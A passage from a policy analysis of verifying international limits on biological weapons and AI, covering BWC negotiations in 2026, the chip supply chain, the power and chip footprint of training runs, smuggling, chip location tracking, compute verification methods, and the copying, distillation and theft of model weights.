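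The larger change may be in how useful governments think biological weapons are. The ban was easy to accept in 1972 partly because germs seemed uncontrollable. A government that expected AI to make their effects more predictable might want such weapons more, and would have more to fear from a rival's secret programme. It would then demand stricter verification, even though the activity had become harder to see. This could happen even if the expectation were wrong, but so far it is only a concern about what governments might conclude.

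In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) argues that calls for an international agreement on the use of AI to make biological weapons are disconnected from reality. Negotiators have not agreed on how to monitor biological weapons work, and such an agreement would require them to monitor the use of AI as well, which is also hard to observe.

### An AI verification system

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The United States had been wary of verification proposals since 2001, so the announcement surprised diplomats. Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that Russia called the announcement "brilliant".

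Little followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) notes that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject and that the government published no plan. At a lunchtime event during the treaty's annual meeting in Geneva on 15 December 2025, Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, suggested that AI could help states complete their declarations, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and investigate outbreaks. He also listed support for "eventual verification measures" as a possibility, but he did not mention AI when he turned to verification at the end. The speakers sidestepped a question about how to keep states from losing confidence in AI-assisted verification.

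The Trench was sceptical from the start. Fluegel saw the speech as an opportunity, but he had also found no further action by early December. He thought it was mainly valuable as a sign of American interest, since he knew of nobody in the field who expected AI to close the gap alone. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* similarly argues that AI could help states compare and interpret information, but cannot create a verification regime that they have not agreed to. States would still have to decide what information to hand over, and Vaynman's doubts about AI as a monitoring tool would apply here too.

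### The talks in late 2026

In December 2022, the treaty's members set up a working group that returned verification to the agenda after more than two decades, according to *A Modular-Incremental Approach to Improving Compliance Verification With the Biological Weapons Convention* (Cropper, Rath and colleagues, 2023). The group also covers scientific advice, declarations and help for poorer countries, and it must agree on its report by consensus. It failed to finish in December 2025, and Russia then blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting.

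In February 2026 states agreed that a further working group should study compliance and verification after the next review conference, in 2027, but they disagreed about what it should discuss. The United States wanted to limit verification to the bans on making, keeping and acquiring weapons and the duty to destroy them. Others wanted it to cover the whole treaty, and some specifically wanted to include the promise of peaceful cooperation. In August the United States also questioned wording about "legally-binding" measures, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

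By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, including almost all the points on what verification talks might cover. Some of the hardest disputes remained. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out transfer controls, where some states want easier access to biological materials and technology and others want to keep the right to refuse exports. Agreement on each paragraph was provisional, so failure to settle the remaining text could undo what had been agreed.

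The group's last session was due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who had chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the whole process risked "imploding". Even an agreement would not provide for inspectors, since the draft only commits states to discuss verification again. The group's chairman wanted the 2027 conference to be able to put some decisions into effect at once, because they might otherwise have to wait for the next one in 2032.

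## AI training: chips, data centres and power

During training, computers repeatedly adjust the numbers inside an AI model until its answers improve. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and enough electricity for a town, whereas a laboratory can regrow a destroyed stock of anthrax from one small sample. Training has the largest physical footprint of any part of AI, so Emery-Xu and colleagues' exception for chips should hold for training if it holds anywhere.

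### A supply chain with few makers

The chips are called AI accelerators, and the most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). They do the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once, much faster than an ordinary processor can. The leading designer is the American company Nvidia.

Very few companies can make leading AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors and also dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and ASML is still the only maker of the lithography machines used to produce the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for such chips today, and expect this to remain true for some years. A monitor could therefore count new chips at a handful of sites.

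The planners of 1946 had a similar hope for uranium mines, but it failed when prospectors found more uranium. The equivalent danger for chips is a second supply chain. American limits on manufacturing equipment have slowed China's efforts to make its own advanced chips. But *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times, notes the objection that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei, a Chinese company, a protected market in which to improve. Chips from a wholly Chinese supply chain would not appear in American or Taiwanese sales records, so export controls may eventually weaken the monitoring that the present bottleneck allows.

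### The footprint of one training run

Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Take a run of 10^26 FLOP that lasts 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. Suppose that each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, but achieves only 35 per cent of this because it spends much of its time waiting for data. Each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. Then

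Chips: 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 37,000

Power: 37,000 × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 51 megawatts (MW)

A developer could use a smaller site by training for longer. Spread over a year, the same run needs about 9,100 chips and 13 MW. This lowers the chance of detection in any one month but gives others more time to respond.

The wording of an agreement changes the footprint much more. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Four would ban training runs above a stated size, with limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. On the assumptions above, the largest permitted runs would need:

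| Limit on one run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 370 | 0.5 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,700 | 5 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP (two proposals) | 370,000 | 510 MW |

A training run above the highest proposed limit would be very hard to hide, but one just above the lowest would use no more power than many ordinary businesses. The proposal with the lowest limit would also monitor any group of more than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen H100s draw about 22 kilowatts, which is less power than a centrifuge plant uses if it makes enough uranium for one bomb a year.

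### The same result from a smaller run

Better training methods let developers reach a given level of performance with less compute, a trend called algorithmic efficiency. Published estimates of this gain are often about threefold a year, and some are roughly twice that. The table applies these rates, and a slower one for comparison, to the 10^26 FLOP run.

| Yearly gain | Chips after two years | Power after two years | Time until the run needs less than 10 MW |
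|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 9,200 | 13 MW | 28 months |
| 3 times | 4,100 | 5.7 MW | 18 months |
| 6 times | 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 11 months |

These rates are very uncertain. Researchers estimate them by comparing older and newer models on the same tests, so the estimates depend on which tests they choose and whether they count better training data as a better method. Some methods may save much less in small runs than in large ones. The best methods are often trade secrets, so a newcomer may lag behind the leading companies. However, the table assumes the chips stay the same, and newer chips that do more work per watt would shrink the site further.

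The leading companies have mostly used these savings to train better models, and their own sites have kept growing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reports that the most powerful models in 2024 had been trained with about 10^25 FLOP. On the assumptions above, the largest data centre of late 2026 could do ten times as much in under five days if it worked on nothing else.

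The leaders' newest projects will therefore probably stay easy to see, but a smaller group could use a site perhaps a tenth of the size to repeat what the leaders did two years earlier. Non-proliferation is mainly concerned with the smaller group. If the older level of capability is already dangerous, an agreement has to lower its limit every year to keep covering it, and each reduction makes violations harder to find. A group that can copy a finished model does not need to train one.

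### What satellites and power records show

Estimates of the largest sites' power capacity are now public. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 MW for its computing equipment, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin could reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

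Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds candidate sites through company announcements, news reports and databases, then examines permits and satellite images. If it knows the number and type of chips at a site, it estimates power capacity by multiplying the number of chips by the power each one needs. Otherwise it often estimates capacity from the cooling equipment visible outside. About 80 per cent of the time, its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That is accurate enough to identify an enormous site, but not to be sure that New Carlisle is larger than Colossus 2. Capacity estimates also do not show how much power a site is using or for what.

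Epoch looks mainly for sites that will reach about 100 MW, and its coverage depends on how much companies and local governments publish. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that uses Epoch's data, lists only three Chinese sites among 86. Globaia attributes this to what can be verified from open sources, not to where companies are building. Intelligence agencies presumably know more than open sources show.

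Smaller sites are much harder to recognise. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 MW and could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres. That is about 5,000 watts per square metre, half as much as a gaseous-diffusion plant and about 30 times as much as a centrifuge plant. The site needs cooling towers or large chillers to remove the heat, and these look out of place beside such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American survey in which only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

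In one open project, a computer program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. This suggests that satellites become unreliable below about 10 MW, but the evidence is thin, and a better-funded search might find smaller sites. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues were more hopeful, calling infrared imaging particularly promising for finding hidden data centres, but they gave no minimum size.

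Electricity records can help investigators detect AI training because chips in training draw nearly constant power day and night, unlike most offices. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and some factories do the same. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, few enough for investigators to check one by one. Much smaller loads of 0.1 MW are common among millions of commercial customers. A screening method that wrongly flagged one in a thousand such customers would produce 1,000 false leads for every million screened.

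On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed a law on energy permits, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. Mint's *What's in the Landmark Permitting Bill Heading to Trump's Desk* reports that it requires data centres to report their energy use to the US Energy Information Administration. This will give the American government better records of domestic data centres. If the agency publishes them, foreign governments will also learn more about these sites, but the United States will not get similar information about theirs in return.

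### Hidden and divided sites

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government disguised a site's appearance, power supply or heat, outsiders could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, although those near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They add that nobody has studied deliberate concealment well.

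A developer might also split a training run between several smaller sites linked by a network, an approach called distributed training. The sites have to exchange results, and slow connections can waste much of the chips' time. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues made the cautious assumption that developers would be able to do this with little loss of efficiency. (Trager is also one of the three political scientists who made the 2024 claim.) On that assumption, ten sites with 3,700 chips each would do the work of the single site above, and each would draw only about 5 MW.

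Dividing secret training among more sites can make it easier to discover, because it involves more staff, contractors and deliveries. If each of ten sites had an independent 10 per cent chance of discovery, the chance of at least one being found would be about 65 per cent. One discovery might not reveal the other sites, but it would give investigators a place to start.

### Sales records and smuggling

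A monitor can track the chips instead of searching for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only about 15 per cent of the total in specific buildings. They expect that further work could trace many of the other chips to owners, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A million chips like those in the calculation above could carry out 27 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. Most of the unaccounted-for chips are probably doing ordinary work for small companies, but a monitor cannot confirm this from sales records.

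These records usually end with the first buyer, and smugglers exploit that. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In a November 2025 case, chips allegedly went through Thailand and Malaysia. Neither case was a conviction. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* quotes a senator's office, which said reports had identified at least eight Chinese networks with transactions of more than $100 million each.

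Gregory Allen, a technology analyst who formerly worked on military AI at the Pentagon, told NPR in *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) that billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China, and that some were at military research organisations. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had denied that chips were being diverted, but on 1 December 2026 he told lawmakers in private that some had been. The Business Times reports that he conceded these were Nvidia's chips, but a lawmaker quoted in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) said that he did not specifically say so.

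Nobody has published a reliable total, but even these rough figures matter when training runs need fewer chips each year. If a chip and its share of a server cost 30,000 dollars, the 37,000 chips in the calculation would cost about 1.1 billion dollars, so several billion dollars' worth would be enough for a few such runs. If the number of chips needed fell to a third each year, the same run would need 4,100 chips after two years. Those would cost about 120 million dollars, close to the value of one smuggling network's transactions. A level of smuggling that is tolerable in one year may therefore be serious two years later, even if the number of smuggled chips does not rise.

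Governments can also allow chips to spread. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had been shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. If the approved chips had been shipped, and each matched the chip in the calculation, China would have gained enough for about two dozen simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP, with the American government's knowledge.

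Early suspicion does not guarantee an early response either. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, for suspected smuggling before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist about a year later, on 23 November 2026, after press reports about Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive had caused a scandal. Better sensors would not have removed this delay, because both departments already knew about the case.

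### Location rules in late 2026

A chip that reports its location would extend the record beyond the first buyer. One method measures how long the chip takes to respond to a signal from a trusted server nearby. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If the signal goes out and the response returns within five thousandths of a second, the chip cannot be more than 750 kilometres away. A slow response proves little, because the network may be busy. The chip also has to identify itself with a secret code that nobody can copy, or another machine could respond in its place.

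Nvidia has a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses signal delays and data from the servers. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made it compulsory for newer cloud companies outside the United States. The tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million chips Epoch counted. Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has not said how it would punish customers who refuse to cooperate.

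As of early December, no American law required location checks. The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed by 42 votes to none in March 2026. Press reports differ on whether it would make location tracking compulsory. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says it would not. The text quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* supports this, since it requires exported chips to have some mechanism for detecting diversion and lists several kinds, from which the Commerce Department would choose. Lawmakers circulated revised versions in November, so the final rule could be stricter.

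Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that the committee's text calls for "periodic" rather than surprise inspections, so an owner could move chips before inspectors came. Nuclear inspectors ask for short-notice access for the same reason. The text also gives the government up to a year to introduce the requirement. If efficiency tripled each year, the number of chips needed for a given result would fall by two-thirds in that time.

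In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him, though not in writing, that they could track the chips. Nvidia's tool shows that some form of location check works with willing customers, but not that it would withstand a determined smuggler.

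Congress was considering adding this and other chip bills to the annual defence bill. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (3 December 2026), one campaigner for tighter AI rules put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65 per cent. A separate bill, which the Senate has passed and sent to the House, would reward people who report smuggling with 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines.

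Even a perfect location system would not show who is using a chip. Chinese developers have rented restricted chips in data centres abroad, which can be done without moving the chips from where the seller said they would be. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against this. It takes effect after 90 days and requires overseas data centres to limit remote access, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. To enforce it, officials will need records of customers as well as chips.

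The American measures are also one-sided. The Chip Security Act would apply to chips that leave the United States, so it could help Washington monitor China but not help China check what American companies train at home. A treaty that limited both countries would also need a way to verify training inside the United States.

### Checking what a data centre computes

Research on verifying such a treaty has become more detailed since 2024. Wasil and colleagues listed ten methods, including satellites, customs records, inspections and chips that report forbidden uses. They described how a cheat might evade each method and hoped that combining them would make up for their individual weaknesses. They tested none of them and called their list an initial step.

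In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say a monitor has to check both that the declared work was what the owner said it was and that no undeclared work took place, in known or hidden data centres. They propose six largely independent layers of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that copy the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power, protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work.

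To let a monitor check declared work, an owner could save records at many points during training. The monitor could then repeat a random sample of the steps on chips that both sides trust. If 1 per cent of the steps were false, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false step. If the run had 10,000 steps of equal size, repeating 300 would take 3 per cent of the original compute. But the monitor would also have to check that the owner had not designed the data or code to make forbidden work look innocent. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

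Power meters would help a monitor find work that the owner did not declare. The monitor would estimate how much electricity the declared work should have used and compare this with the metered total. At a very large site, a small error in the estimate could hide a large training run. Five per cent of New Carlisle's 1,037 MW is about 52 MW, enough for the whole run of 10^26 FLOP. The monitor would therefore need very precise estimates or other evidence, such as data copied from the network.

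*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposed recording evidence of all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. This would need fewer devices than monitoring every chip, but someone would still have to determine from the record whether the computing complied with the rules. The method also cannot detect hidden data centres.

| Method | What it could detect | State of development | What a rival could learn |
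|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large sites | In use, doubtful below about 10 MW | Little beyond what satellites already see |
| Location signals | Chips that have moved | In limited commercial use | Where the chips are |
| Power and other sensors | Work missing from the declaration | Meters exist, but the analysis needs research | How busy the site is |
| Devices on the network between chips | A run that differs from its description | Suitable devices and analysis still needed | Possibly models and data |
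| Features inside the chips | What each chip has computed | Basic security features common, verification uses unproven | Possibly models, data and code |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | False declarations and hidden sites | Could start with little preparation | Whatever the staff know |

Most of the evidence for these methods is technical argument and expert opinion. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but they warn that a cheat could probably get round the technical layers until much more research is done. The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly calls hardware control feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice".

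Harack and colleagues are more optimistic, although they also conclude that states could not verify rules about data-centre computing today. They think states could do so after five years of serious effort, even if methods improve quickly and developers can divide their training runs. They expect rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain much harder to verify, because armed forces will not want foreigners to examine the weapons' software.

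### Secrets in the same building

A data centre may hold a company's most valuable model, its customers' data and work for an intelligence agency. An inspector who could read it all would learn far more than whether the owner had kept to a treaty. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security therefore applies strongly here, and Harack and colleagues call it the central political challenge for some of the agreements they consider.

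The suggested solution is a small data centre that both countries have inspected and helped to secure. Its computers would check encrypted records against the rules and release only the verdict. This would give both sides some of what Vaynman calls demonstrable control. But each would have to be sure that the other had not secretly rigged the equipment to leak information, which is much easier to check for a power meter than for an advanced chip.

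Some devices could help to enforce a treaty as well as monitor it. A chip that works only with permission could do this, but it would also let whoever gives the permission shut down another country's computers. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any such shutdown. A government that depends on AI for its defence might still refuse the device.

Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly confident that monitors could keep track of chips they already know about, because inspectors could keep watching them and, as a last resort, cut off a site's power. They are also confident about tracking new chips while so few factories can make them. They expect monitors to have the most difficulty finding existing chips at hidden sites. A full count of new chips would stop that hidden stock from growing, so the count becomes less useful the longer governments wait to start it. Harack and colleagues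 allow five years for building a verification system. If efficiency tripled each year over that period, a result that now takes 37,000 chips would take about 150. A site with that many chips would draw about 0.2 MW, and outsiders would probably need an informant or a record of the chips to find it.

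## Trained AI models: copying, release and imitation

Monitoring chips and power stations is most useful while a developer is still training a model. Training produces a file, and anyone who obtains a copy can use the model without repeating the training. Emery-Xu and colleagues made their exception for chips because chips are physical and few firms can make them, neither of which is true of the file.

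### A model as a file

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers and combines them with the weights to work out the reply, one piece at a time. Anyone who has the weights and a fairly short program can run the model.

Developers often store each weight in one byte. For a model with a trillion weights,

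File: 10^12 weights × 1 byte = 1 terabyte (TB)

Memory of one server: 8 chips × 141 gigabytes ≈ 1.13 TB

The file fits on one portable drive, and the model fits in a single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. The server then has about 0.13 TB of working memory left for conversations in progress. The Russian site vc.ru reports that a larger model, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, it would need three such servers.

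Making ten uranium bombs takes about 50,000 SWU of enrichment work starting from natural uranium, ten times as much as making one, whereas making ten copies of a trained model takes only ten drives. If someone steals 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, that amount is missing from the store, and stray particles may show where it went. Copying a model file leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector cannot tell whether it has been copied by checking that it is still there. Anthrax is a closer parallel because it can be regrown from a sample, though this takes some skill.

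### Open release

A model spreads most simply when its developer publishes the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the benefits. Users can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to their own work and rely on it not to change. But they can also remove its safeguards, and the developer can never withdraw it.

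An open release is easy to detect because the developer announces it, so p in the first section's illustration is close to 1. But n is zero because no response can recall the copies, so any control has to come before the release.

Several groups have measured how far open models trail closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's service. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months. It combines many tests into one index and measures the time since the leading closed model was last not significantly better than the best open one. This standard is lenient towards open models, which need to score higher in only 5 per cent of resampled comparisons. If an open model's central score must be higher than the closed model's, the lag is six months.

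Epoch adds that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that it cannot score models that companies have not released. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's four-month figure, the gap would be nearly eight months.

AISI measured only cyber skills. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this simulation as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the simulation as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind, and the network had no active defenders. Epoch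 AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, reports a similar lag in cyber skills for GLM-5.2's successor.

| Measurement | Lag of open models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter standard |
| AISI, cyber, models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, cyber, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

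A lag of a few months can still leave a large gap in ability if the leaders have just made a big advance. In April 2026, AISI saw one of the largest jumps it has recorded, from two closed models, and warned that its figures do not predict how soon open models will match it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model on cyber tasks when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

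How close Kimi K3 comes to leading American models depends on the test. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Kimi K3 rivalled leading American models on key benchmarks, which Axios took as a sign of how fast a lead can shrink. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that joint testing by AISI and CAISI found the model far behind on offensive cyber tasks. It failed the hardest levels of a test based on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. Amodei's estimate was about cyber capabilities, so the general benchmark results do not refute it.

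### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor who distills a model without permission gains some of its ability without having its weights.

American companies made a series of such accusations in 2026. In February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had distilled its models (Liu, 2026, *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*). Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Anthropic, 2026, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). In June, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign it knew of (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against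 Chinese firm lack substance*). American government agencies named six Chinese companies on 8 September, and OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation at the end of that month (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

Anthropic said that the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and that data attached to other requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that nearly half the traffic in MiniMax's campaign moved to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

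These details make the accusations credible, but outsiders cannot check them because Anthropic published its conclusions but not its records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused and has long supported export controls. The American agencies may have relied partly on what the accusing companies told them, so their advisory is not clearly independent confirmation.

China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The technique is common, but that does not settle whether these companies used false accounts to get around Anthropic's ban on access from China.

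It is also unclear how much distillation helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much it contributed to China's wider AI industry. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that it contributed at most a little to Kimi K3, because the model performs too well in all areas for copying to be the main explanation.

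Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed to reach broadly similar abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The evidence is patchy, and part of it comes from DeepSeek's own work. DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller ones, and the smallest lost most of R1's ability.

| Model | Active weights | Competition maths (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
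|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Anthropic argues that distilling at scale requires advanced chips, so the practice strengthens the case for export controls. A rough calculation supports this only in part. Epoch thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, so for a model like R1 the total is

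6 × 37 × 10^9 × 100 × 10^9 ≈ 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP

On the previous section's assumptions, 100 chips could do this in about a week, and no satellite would find them. But the company must already have a good model to improve, and Epoch points out that strong reasoning usually also needs large-scale training by trial and error. Access to chips therefore limits who can build that starting model much more than it limits the copying.

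The company whose model is being copied through distillation has the best chance of noticing. Each request may look innocent, and the copying becomes apparent only when tens of thousands of similar requests arrive from many accounts. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. A government that wanted to monitor distillation would need private companies to hand over their records of requests, which contain their customers' questions.

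### Theft

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model itself, including abilities that the developer has kept from the public, while distillation produces only an imperfect imitation. Even so, American officials and commentators often call distillation theft. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, doing so.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a government stealing the weights of a leading closed model. The known cases are less serious. In early 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres in May 2022. He took designs, not a model, and Google did not discover the copying until December 2023, about a year and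 a half later. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none have happened, because a successful thief has no reason to announce the theft and the victim may not know about it.

Companies can slow theft by limiting outgoing traffic. A 1 TB file takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second, but about nine days at a hundredth of that speed, which gives security staff more time to notice. An employee with a drive and access to the right machine would avoid the limit. Either way, the company itself has to detect the theft, because a foreign inspector counting its chips would see no change.

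### What a monitor can still see

A stolen or downloaded model still needs chips to run, and heavy use needs many of them. Suppose a model has 37 billion active weights and performs two operations per active weight for each token it generates. If each chip achieves 10^14 operations a second, a tenth of its peak because fetching weights from memory slows it down, it can generate about 1,350 tokens a second. That is enough for 27 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) at 50 tokens a second each.

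| Agents working at once | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | 11 kilowatts |
| 10,000 | 370 | 0.5 MW |
| 190,000 | 7,000 | 10 MW |
| 1 million | 37,000 | 52 MW |

These figures could easily be several times too high or too low, and a larger model would need more chips. If they are roughly right, a million agents need about as many chips as the 10^26 FLOP training run in the previous section, while a few hundred need a single server. A monitor might therefore notice a state running AI throughout its economy or armed forces, but would probably miss a small group using the same model for cyberattacks.

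Even when a data centre is visible, it may be hard to tell what the model is doing. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) applies Vaynman and Volpe's idea of distinguishability to large general-purpose models. He argues that civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart because it is easy to switch between them. The same model might help diagnose patients in a hospital and triage the wounded on a battlefield, or plan deliveries for a shop and supplies for an army.

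Companies that offer a model only through their own service can record requests, refuse some of them and ban customers, although the fraudulent accounts show how customers get round a ban. They lose these powers once someone else has the weights.

Open release does give monitors one advantage, because any government can download the model and test it. AISI and CAISI did not need Moonshot's permission to study Kimi K3, just as the United States did not need Soviet permission to photograph silos. They can examine an open model far more thoroughly than a satellite can examine a missile. But testers can measure only the capabilities they manage to draw out of the model. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to tune them for its tasks. Monitors also cannot test the versions that users modify in private.

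### More ability from the same training

Many proposed rules use training compute as a sign of how capable a model will be. This has become less reliable since developers learned to get better answers by using more compute when the model runs. A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers, and users can have a model try a task many times and keep the best result. If one attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, the first section's formula for repeated chances of detection gives twenty independent attempts an 88 per cent chance of at least one success, at twenty times the running cost. This works only if the user can recognise a success. It suits cyberattacks well because an attacker can easily tell whether a program has broken into a computer. Real attempts are less independent than the formula assumes, since a model may repeat the same mistake.

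Trained models are often cheap to run. AISI estimates that a full attempt at its simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

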